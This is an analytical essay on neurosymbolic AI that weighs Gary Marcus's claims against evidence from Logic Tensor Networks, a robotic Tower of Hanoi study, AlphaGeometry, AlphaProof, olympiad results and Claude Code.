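Artur d'Avila Garcez, of City, University of London, had been combining logic with neural networks for about 20 years when Marcus's paper came out. One method in this tradition translates rules into a network's wiring. For example, the rules "C if A and B" and "C if D" each get their own hidden unit. The unit for "C if A and B" receives a signal of 1 from each input that is true and fires only if the total exceeds 1.5, so it needs both. The unit for "C if D" fires whenever D is true, and the output unit for C fires if either hidden unit does. If the outputs also feed back into the inputs, C can trigger further rules, and the network settles when no new conclusions follow. Researchers have proved for several kinds of logic that the settled state matches the conclusions the rules allow.

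Training on data can then adjust the weights to correct a bad rule, and another algorithm extracts the revised rules from the network. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare the two translations to a compiler and a decompiler.

However, each unit stands for one complete statement, such as "Tom is a cat", so the rule "every cat is an animal" needs a separate copy for each cat. Marcus wants an operation that also covers cats nobody has listed. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, called this limitation the "propositional fixation" of neural networks. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb agreed in 2020 that networks could represent only fragments of first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some". They describe unification, the algorithm that finds values for variables so that two expressions match, as notoriously hard to implement in a network, and think it is most practical to leave it to symbolic code. Researchers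 have since found variable-like mechanisms in LLMs, which suggests that training can take networks further than this, though without guarantees.

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also explain why "every" is hard to learn. One example can establish that some cat is black, but no finite set of examples can establish that every cat is an animal. A learner has to draw that conclusion without proof and be ready to retract it.

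### A Logic Tensor Network at work

Logic Tensor Networks, which d'Avila Garcez helped to develop, put the rules into the training objective and leave the network's structure unchanged. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine et al., 2020) describes the method in full. Each statement has a truth value from 0 to 1, and a neural network computes the values of the basic statements. For a picture x, an image classifier might output cat(x) = 0.9 and animal(x) = 0.6.

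The rule "every cat is an animal" becomes "if x is a cat, then x is an animal". Write $a$ for the truth of cat(x) and $b$ for the truth of animal(x). A common formula for the truth of the implication is

$$I(a,b) = 1 - a + ab .$$

When $a$ and $b$ are 0 or 1, this agrees with ordinary logic, since the rule is false only if x is a cat and not an animal. The classifier's outputs give

$$I(0.9,\,0.6) = 1 - 0.9 + 0.54 = 0.64 ,$$

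so the loss, the amount by which the rule falls short of complete truth, is $L = 1 - 0.64 = 0.36$. Training reduces the loss by following its slopes:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = -a = -0.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 1 - b = 0.4 .$$

Raising animal(x) therefore reduces the loss more than twice as fast as lowering cat(x). If training could change the two outputs directly, a step of size 0.1 would raise animal(x) to 0.69 and lower cat(x) to 0.86, and the rule's truth value would rise to about 0.73. In practice, training uses these slopes to adjust the network's weights through backpropagation, so the correction also affects the outputs for other pictures. The network can learn from this picture without a label.

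To judge the rule over $n$ pictures, Badreddine and colleagues combine the truth values $I_1, \dots, I_n$ as

$$1 - \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(1 - I_i)^p\right)^{1/p} .$$

If the rule is completely true for two pictures and 0.64 true for a third, its overall truth is 0.88 with $p = 1$, which is the plain average, and 0.79 with $p = 2$. A larger $p$ gives more weight to the worst violations.

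### LeCun's objection and the cost of soft logic

The cat example shows that logic can be combined with learning by gradients, contrary to Yann LeCun's objection that logic is discrete whereas gradients need smooth functions. Combining them also helps in practice, at least on small problems. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications*, trained a network to recognize handwritten digits when only 1% of the examples had labels. It reached 95.0% accuracy from the labels alone. Adding rules, such as "if two images both show a zero, they show the same digit", raised this to 96.9% with the formula above and 97.3% with a modified version. However, two other standard formulas for implication made the network less accurate than it was without rules, at 90.6% and 94.0%.

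LeCun is right about *exact* logic, though, and softening it causes problems. Under the formula above, "if x is a cat, then x is a cat" is only 0.75 true when cat(x) = 0.5. Training can also satisfy a rule in the wrong way. In the example, part of the correction made the classifier less confident that a cat was a cat. Van Krieken and colleagues describe a worse case for the rule "all ravens are black". A network that starts at 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" could end at 0.3 and 1. The score for "black" rises because the object is probably a raven, yet the score for "raven" falls.

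The word "every" also means much less in a Logic Tensor Network. A variable stands for a finite list of examples, so training pushes the network to obey the rule for those examples only. Van Krieken and colleagues acknowledge that this treatment of "every" gives up soundness, the guarantee that true premises never lead to a false conclusion. Belle and Marcus (2026) also acknowledge, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, that a network may not obey the rules in its loss function once training is over. Marcus wanted symbols mainly because they are reliable outside the training distribution, and soft logic doesn't provide that reliability.

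LeCun's objection does not apply to systems in which gradients never pass through the symbols. AlphaGo's search, for example, is discrete, but its network still learns by gradient descent from records of games.

### Integration or two components

D'Avila Garcez's 2025 article distinguishes two approaches. *Integration* builds logic into a network's architecture or loss function. A *hybrid system*, in his narrow sense, keeps two components that communicate, such as when a proof checker examines an LLM's output. Marcus uses "hybrid" for both approaches.

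D'Avila Garcez hopes to recover exact reasoning through what he calls the neurosymbolic cycle: extract rules from a partly trained network, reason with them, build the results back into the network, and train it further. In his example, comparing the heights of block towers and comparing handwritten digits both depend on the rule that if A exceeds B and B exceeds C, then A exceeds C. A system that extracts this rule from the towers can reuse it for digits, and the rule holds for towers of any height. Marcus's perceptron could not generalize this way.

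But d'Avila Garcez calls rule extraction the main bottleneck, and says it may be impossible for networks as large as LLMs. Researchers can measure an extracted rule's "fidelity", how closely it matches the network's behavior. A rule with high fidelity can still be false, because the network may be wrong.

Keeping two components avoids this problem, since the rules are explicit from the start. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, thinks combining them is a mistake. He has compared hybrids to using an electric motor to inject gasoline into an old engine. His point is that the symbolic part is obsolete if networks can do the whole job. Marcus replies that this is an analogy rather than an argument, and that useful hybrids already exist. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb add that Hinton equates symbolic AI with expert systems, the hand-written rule programs of the 1980s, and overlooks symbolic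 methods that learn. These are good answers to the claim that hybrids are pointless today, but networks may still make hybrids unnecessary eventually, which only experiments can settle.

### A robot plays Tower of Hanoi

In *The Price Is Not Right*, Duggan, Lorang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on a simulated robot arm. The robot had to move a tower of blocks from one platform to another, one block at a time, without putting a larger block on a smaller one. This takes at least seven moves with three blocks and 15 with four.

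The purely neural system was π0, a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete three-block games. They trained the hybrid on only 50 demonstrations of moving single blocks, with no games. A solver used these demonstrations and human labels for the steps to derive symbolic operators, which specify what must be true before a move and what changes after it. A conventional planner then chains the operators into a plan, while neural networks locate the blocks and carry out each step. The researchers also tested a second version of the VLA, which they gave a perfect plan one instruction at a time.

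| | Hybrid | VLA | VLA with a perfect plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on a single move | 99% | 87% | 60% |
| Success with three blocks | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Success with four blocks (new to all three) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Energy for training (megajoules) | 0.85 | 68.5 | 64.9 |
| Energy per three-block game (kilojoules) | 0.83 | 7.96 | 6.94 |

The three-block result seems to be weak evidence about planning. If each move succeeds independently 87% of the time, seven moves in a row succeed with probability $0.87^7 \approx 0.38$, close to the VLA's 34%. The same calculation for the hybrid gives $0.99^7 \approx 0.93$, close to its 95%. Errors in carrying out moves could therefore explain almost the whole gap. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of the VLA's failures to poor execution, and giving the VLA a perfect plan didn't help.

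The four-block result is better evidence for Marcus. If execution errors were the only problem, the VLA would have succeeded at a rate of about $0.87^{15} \approx 0.12$, but it never succeeded. Both versions appeared to replay the three-block game, carrying the top block to the right-hand platform when it belonged in the middle, even though one of them had received the correct instruction. The hybrid's planner could handle a fourth block because its operators apply to any block, which is the advantage Marcus claims for operations over variables.

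However, Tower of Hanoi is ideal for a symbolic planner because it has few objects, complete rules and a goal that is easy to write in logic. The hybrid also received its start and goal in symbolic form, while the ordinary VLA was told only to "Play Towers of Hanoi". A purpose-built planner can show that explicit rules carry over to a larger puzzle, but not how a robot would find the right symbols in a messy kitchen, where much of the difficulty is deciding which objects and facts matter. The energy figures are similarly limited, since the hybrid's savings come partly from its narrow abilities.

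General models can also do some of this planning. GPT-5, a 2025 model, produced an optimal plan from images in 84% of cases and an invalid one in the rest. *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance*, an article from the researchers' university, Tufts, reports their conclusion that LLMs and VLAs may be the wrong foundation for efficient, reliable AI. That conclusion is too broad to draw from one VLA's failure at one simulated puzzle.

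*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) offers some support from a different design, in which a neural network proposes actions and symbolic constraints limit it to those possible in the current situation. With these constraints, open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters substantially outperformed larger models that chose actions directly from their observations.

### Where Marcus fits

Marcus doesn't commit to any of these designs. Belle and Marcus call neurosymbolic AI a "broad church" that includes Logic Tensor Networks, planners that control robots, and LLMs that translate questions into logic for a separate solver. His 2020 requirements, such as variable binding and structured knowledge, specify what a system must be able to do but not how to join its parts. The cycle he describes, in which perception updates an explicit model and a reasoner uses it, looks most like Type 3. Type 5 fits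 less well if its variables cover only a list of examples. A Type 1 system would qualify only if it had learned the symbolic machinery, which his mapping test allows.

This is a reasonable research strategy, since nobody knows which design will work best. But it makes the program hard to test, because success with almost any type can count in its favor. Belle and Marcus classify an LLM that runs code as neurosymbolic, but "gloss over" whether it qualifies in the same way as one that calls a logic solver. Since the leading chatbots can all run code, much of Marcus's claim that he has been vindicated depends on the answer.

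## AlphaGeometry and later systems as evidence for Marcus

Since 2024 Marcus has argued that the success of several hybrid systems supports his case. The most useful evidence among them is AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that proves theorems in plane geometry. Researchers have run its symbolic engine with the neural network, without it, and with substitutes for it, so they can measure what each part contributes.

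### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for high-school students. Its geometry problems often require an auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention. A textbook exercise shows the idea: in a triangle with AB = AC, prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, describe how AlphaGeometry handles such a problem in a loop:

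- The symbolic engine applies its rules to the given facts until it proves the goal or can deduce nothing new. Here it gets stuck.
- A language model reads the problem and proposes a construction: let D be the midpoint of BC.
- The engine tries again with the new point. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides, so the angles at B and C match.

On harder problems the loop repeats up to 16 times, and the program pursues as many as 512 different sets of constructions in parallel.

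The engine combines about 75 geometric rules of the form "if X, then Y" with algebra on angles, lengths and ratios. Suppose a, b, c and d are the logarithms of four lengths, so that equal ratios become equal differences. If the engine knows that

$$a - b = b - c \qquad \text{and} \qquad d - c = a - d ,$$

then $a + c = 2b$ and $a + c = 2d$, so $b = d$ and two of the lengths are equal. The engine finds every consequence of this kind within seconds or minutes. But it has no means of choosing a new point, and there are infinitely many it could add.

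Few human geometry proofs exist in machine-readable form, so the language model learned to choose points by training on data from the engine. The engine deduced what it could from each of nearly a billion random diagrams and traced every conclusion back to the premises its proof used. Any premises not needed to draw the objects in the conclusion describe auxiliary constructions, which are points that help the proof but don't appear in the statement. Trinh and colleagues moved these points out of the problem and into the proof, so a model trained to write the proof had to learn to supply them. This produced 100 million distinct theorems with proofs, 9 million of which contain auxiliary constructions.

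### Which part deserves the credit

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems. Two later papers report attempts at the same problems without a neural network. *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists* (Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) uses a technique from the 1970s that turns a diagram into polynomial equations and checks by algebra whether the conclusion follows. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) keeps AlphaGeometry's loop but replaces the language model. Its program, HAGeo, calculates the coordinates of the diagram and looks for coincidences, such as a midpoint that lies on a circle. It adds a few of these points, runs a deduction engine, and tries again with others if that fails.

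| Solver | Neural network? | Problems solved (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | Yes | 0 |
| AlphaGeometry's engine alone | No | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 proposing points | Yes | 15 |
| Wu's method | No | 15 |
| Engine, with hand-written rules for adding points | No | 18 |
| Engine and Wu's method | No | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry | Yes | 25 |
| Faster engine, with random points | No | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry and Wu's method | Yes | 27 |
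| HAGeo | No | 28 |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | Yes | 30 |

The original AlphaGeometry paper made a good case for the hybrid. On a set of 30 problems, adding the trained language model to the symbolic engine led to 11 more solutions, while adding hand-written rules to the same engine led to four more and adding GPT-4 led to only one more. The average IMO gold medalist would have solved 25.9 of the problems.

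The solvers without neural networks weaken that case. Wu's method ran on a laptop and solved 15 problems, 14 of them within five seconds each. It also solved two that AlphaGeometry had missed. Adding points at random worked as well as using the language model to choose them, and HAGeo did better. Olympiad geometry therefore doesn't need a hybrid system, since symbolic methods and a lot of guessing are enough.

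The comparison between random points and the network is not entirely fair, though, because they ran with different engines. Duan and colleagues' engine is about 20 times faster than AlphaGeometry's and can also prove that two differently named points are the same, so random points might have done worse with the original engine. Duan and colleagues also built a larger test of 409 problems, of which random points solved 204, AlphaGeometry 177 and HAGeo 263. But they ran AlphaGeometry on one graphics processor and a 64-core machine, whereas Trinh and colleagues used 10,000 processors for the engine alone.

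Duan and colleagues also found that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong. One step in its solution to a 2020 problem assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line. AlphaGeometry's symbolic engine makes the deductions, so the language model did not hallucinate this step. Duan and colleagues suspect a programming mistake.

Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, improved both the language model and the symbolic engine. The new system solves 42 of 50 problems from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, or 84%, compared with 54% for the original and about 82% for an average gold medalist. Part of the gain came from people extending the formal language, which raised the number of problems it could express from 33 to 44. The engine also became about 300 times faster, but by itself it solves only 16 of the 50.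 The other solutions depend on points that the language models propose.

Those proposals help mostly because there are many of them and they vary. When Chervonyi and colleagues used only a model's most likely suggestion, they solved two of the 26 problems that need extra points. With 32 varied suggestions they solved nine, and with a full search they solved most. This helps explain why random points do so well. The engine discards bad guesses with little computation, so the guesser doesn't have to be very good.

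### Marcus's claim of July 2024

In July 2024 Google DeepMind announced that AlphaGeometry 2 and a second system, AlphaProof, had together solved four of the six problems at that year's IMO, reaching the silver-medal standard. AlphaProof works in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explains that a neural network proposes steps and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, a search explores the most promising branches, and Lean accepts or rejects each step. The network also learned from Lean's checks during training, practicing on about 80 million formal problems that an LLM had translated from a million ordinary ones. A bad translation did no harm in practice, since the network could still try to prove or disprove the resulting formal statement.

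The same division of labor holds for any proof that an AI system writes in Lean. The network finds the proof and Lean verifies it. Lean can't verify that the formal statement matches the original problem, so someone still has to check that.

In *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic*, Marcus (2024) called the result a "powerful proof of concept" and concluded that neural networks and symbols can be "profitably combined, contra Hinton and LeCun". He also saw in it two of the five proposals that he and Doug Lenat made in 2023 for joining LLMs to symbolic systems such as Cyc. One was to have the symbolic system check an LLM's output, as Lean and the geometry engine do. The other was to use the symbolic system as a source of truth that pushes an LLM toward correct answers, which Marcus compares to the engine's synthetic training data.

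Marcus attached two caveats. People had translated the olympiad problems into formal language. He called this "a kind of cheat" and compared it to the way engineers had encoded *Romeo and Juliet* for Cyc. He also wrote that hybrids are no panacea, because AI also needs a store of knowledge and a way to derive cognitive models from text and video.

Neural networks have since taken over much of the translation. Chervonyi and colleagues gave Gemini, Google's general-purpose LLM, a few dozen examples and asked it to translate 44 olympiad problems into AlphaGeometry's language. It succeeded with 33. At the 2025 IMO, the automated system took the geometry problem in ordinary language and solved it in 20 seconds. In this narrow domain, an LLM has largely removed the bottleneck that Marcus saw in Cyc. This is a success for hybrid systems, but it relied on the kind of network whose grasp of meaning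 he doubts.

The 2024 post also made the stronger claim that there can be "no path to AGI without neurosymbolic AI", where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI with the full range of human abilities. Olympiad geometry can't support this claim, because it is a closed domain with complete rules, and solvers with no neural network can master it. At most, it shows that the symbolic engine is indispensable in geometry, and that conclusion held for only a year.

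### Olympiad gold in ordinary language

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reported that a language model had reached gold-medal level at that year's IMO. The models solved five of the six problems, including the geometry problem, and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, with no translation into a formal one. This was a rapid change, since Chervonyi and colleagues list OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, as solving none of their 50 geometry problems.

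Marcus had written a year earlier that LLMs "literally can't sanity-check their own work" and are "simply never going to work reliably". An olympiad proof earns full marks only if the whole argument is sound, so a model that earns full marks on five problems must be avoiding or catching most of its own errors. The gold medals are therefore strong evidence against the first statement, but weaker evidence against the second, because six problems are too few to measure reliability and human graders had to judge whether the proofs were correct.

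Marcus can reply that such models are less purely neural than they look. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he argued that reasoning models borrow classical techniques such as search, trying several solutions and combining the results. He also suspected that companies train them heavily on data generated by symbolic rules. Both claims may well be true, but neither technique resembles the explicit reasoner over structured knowledge that he asked for in 2020. Rules that generate training data aren't used during the contest, and a program that runs a network several times and picks an answer contains no mathematical knowledge of its own.

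AlphaGeometry 2 uses its language models only to suggest points, but they were trained on complete proofs. Chervonyi and colleagues had these models write whole proofs and checked each step. No model completed a proof, but most steps were valid or at least correct. The researchers conclude that LLMs may eventually manage without symbolic engines, but that mathematics will need such tools until models are faster and stop hallucinating. This is a practical argument for hybrids, but Marcus would reject the idea that the need for them may be temporary.

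### From geometry engines to Claude Code

In the same July 2025 essay, Marcus extended the word "neurosymbolic" to general chatbots that write and run code. His main examples were OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4. Grok 4 scored much higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, when it could use tools. Marcus also cited results on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models broke down at eight disks when they had to write out the moves themselves, but another group got much better results by letting models such as o3 write a program instead.

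The Hanoi result supports Marcus's view of what symbols are good for. A program carries out the 255th move as accurately as the first, while a network that writes out moves one at a time can make a mistake on any of them. However, the LLM wrote the program, and a correct program for Hanoi works for any number of disks. The LLM may have remembered it, since the puzzle is a standard programming exercise. Either way, the general rule came from the network, and the symbolic part only executed it. In 2020 Marcus had instead expected learning to supply the perception and symbols to supply the abstraction.

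Marcus acknowledged some of this himself. He noted that LLMs write good code for familiar tasks but often buggy code for unfamiliar ones, and that o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor o1. He doubted that "bolting code interpreters onto LLMs" would lead to AGI, and repeated his 2020 caveat that a hybrid architecture isn't enough.

In April 2026, Marcus made a stronger claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and editing software, whose source code had leaked. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described a 3,167-line "kernel" in a file called print.ts, with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, as "straight out of classical symbolic AI". He wrote that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic", and called this a massive vindication.

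This is his weakest evidence. Almost all software has branch points, and counting them doesn't show whether they are used to reason about the user's problem or just to handle settings, errors and output. Marcus says the file matches patterns, but gives no example of a decision it makes that the LLM would otherwise get wrong. He also offers no comparison like the ones for AlphaGeometry. To credit the symbolic part, one would have to show that the same LLM does worse inside a much simpler program. To rule out scaling, one would have to show that a smaller LLM does about as well inside the same program.

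Marcus's description also fits GPT-2, which he calls a pure LLM. He points to the "deterministic, symbolic loop" around the model, but every LLM needs a loop of ordinary code that picks the next word from the network's output, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

Critics reply that Marcus has retreated. They argue that endorsing LLMs that call ordinary software is a far weaker position than the one he defended in 2020, and that almost nobody disputes the value of running programs. Marcus answers that he never wanted to discard deep learning, and quotes his 2018 article *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which called deep learning "one tool among many" and proposed integrating it with symbolic systems.

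The 2018 quotation refutes the charge that Marcus once opposed neural networks altogether. He could add that he already defined hybrids loosely in 2020, when he counted OpenAI's Rubik's cube hand as one. But the critics' main complaint is about what a hybrid must contain, which the quotation doesn't address. In 2020 he called for much more than a Python interpreter, which has no knowledge of containers, people or cookies.

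Mättas, Järv and Tammet's 2026 *A survey of neurosymbolic artificial intelligence* addresses whether running code is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, which Belle and Marcus left open. It counts a system as neurosymbolic only if the system has symbolic structures with well-defined meanings, such as rules, programs or proofs, and operations on those structures take a direct part in learning or inference. It treats calling a tool as "adjacent context" unless the model produces something that explicit operations then execute or check.

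AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof clearly meet this standard. An LLM that looks up a web page doesn't, but one that writes a program and uses the result probably does. Claude Code would then qualify because it runs and tests the code it writes, which has little to do with the 486 branches. Leading AI systems increasingly rely on running code, so Marcus can point to a real trend. But the trend vindicates him only modestly, because a system can meet the standard without any of the last three steps of his program.

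### Are symbols necessary, or only useful?

In his posts, Marcus tends to conflate the claims that symbols help AI, that AI can't do without them, and that it needs all four of his steps. The evidence for the first claim is excellent. GPT-4 alone solved none of the 30 geometry problems, while a small language model with a symbolic engine solved 25, and code tools improve much stronger models. These results count against Hinton's dismissal of hybrid systems.

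Whether AI needs symbols depends on what one wants from it. The 2025 gold medals show that a language model can solve very hard problems without a symbolic engine. But a proof that has passed the Lean proof checker is guaranteed to be correct, and a neural network alone cannot guarantee this. That matters for Marcus's case because he defined robust AI by its reliability. However, such guarantees exist only where people can state the problem exactly, and his program was meant for everyday situations where they cannot, such as working out whether a child ate a cookie.

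AlphaGeometry is the best evidence for the four steps together, though Marcus cites it mainly for the first. It combines a neural network with symbols, has geometric knowledge built in, reasons over that knowledge, and keeps an explicit record of points and their relations that grows with each deduction. But experts wrote the knowledge by hand for a small domain of points, lines and circles, and Chervonyi and colleagues report that extending it even to inequalities would require a long list of new rules.

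There is no comparable evidence for general-purpose AI. Marcus wrote in 2026 that the first of his four steps "has already come to pass" and that the other three will follow in time. So by his own account, Claude Code, which he calls the biggest advance since the LLM, happened without those three. He would say that Claude Code is still too unreliable to count as robust. That is a fair reason to keep looking for something better, but not yet a reason to think that it needs the kind of knowledge, reasoning and world models he describes.
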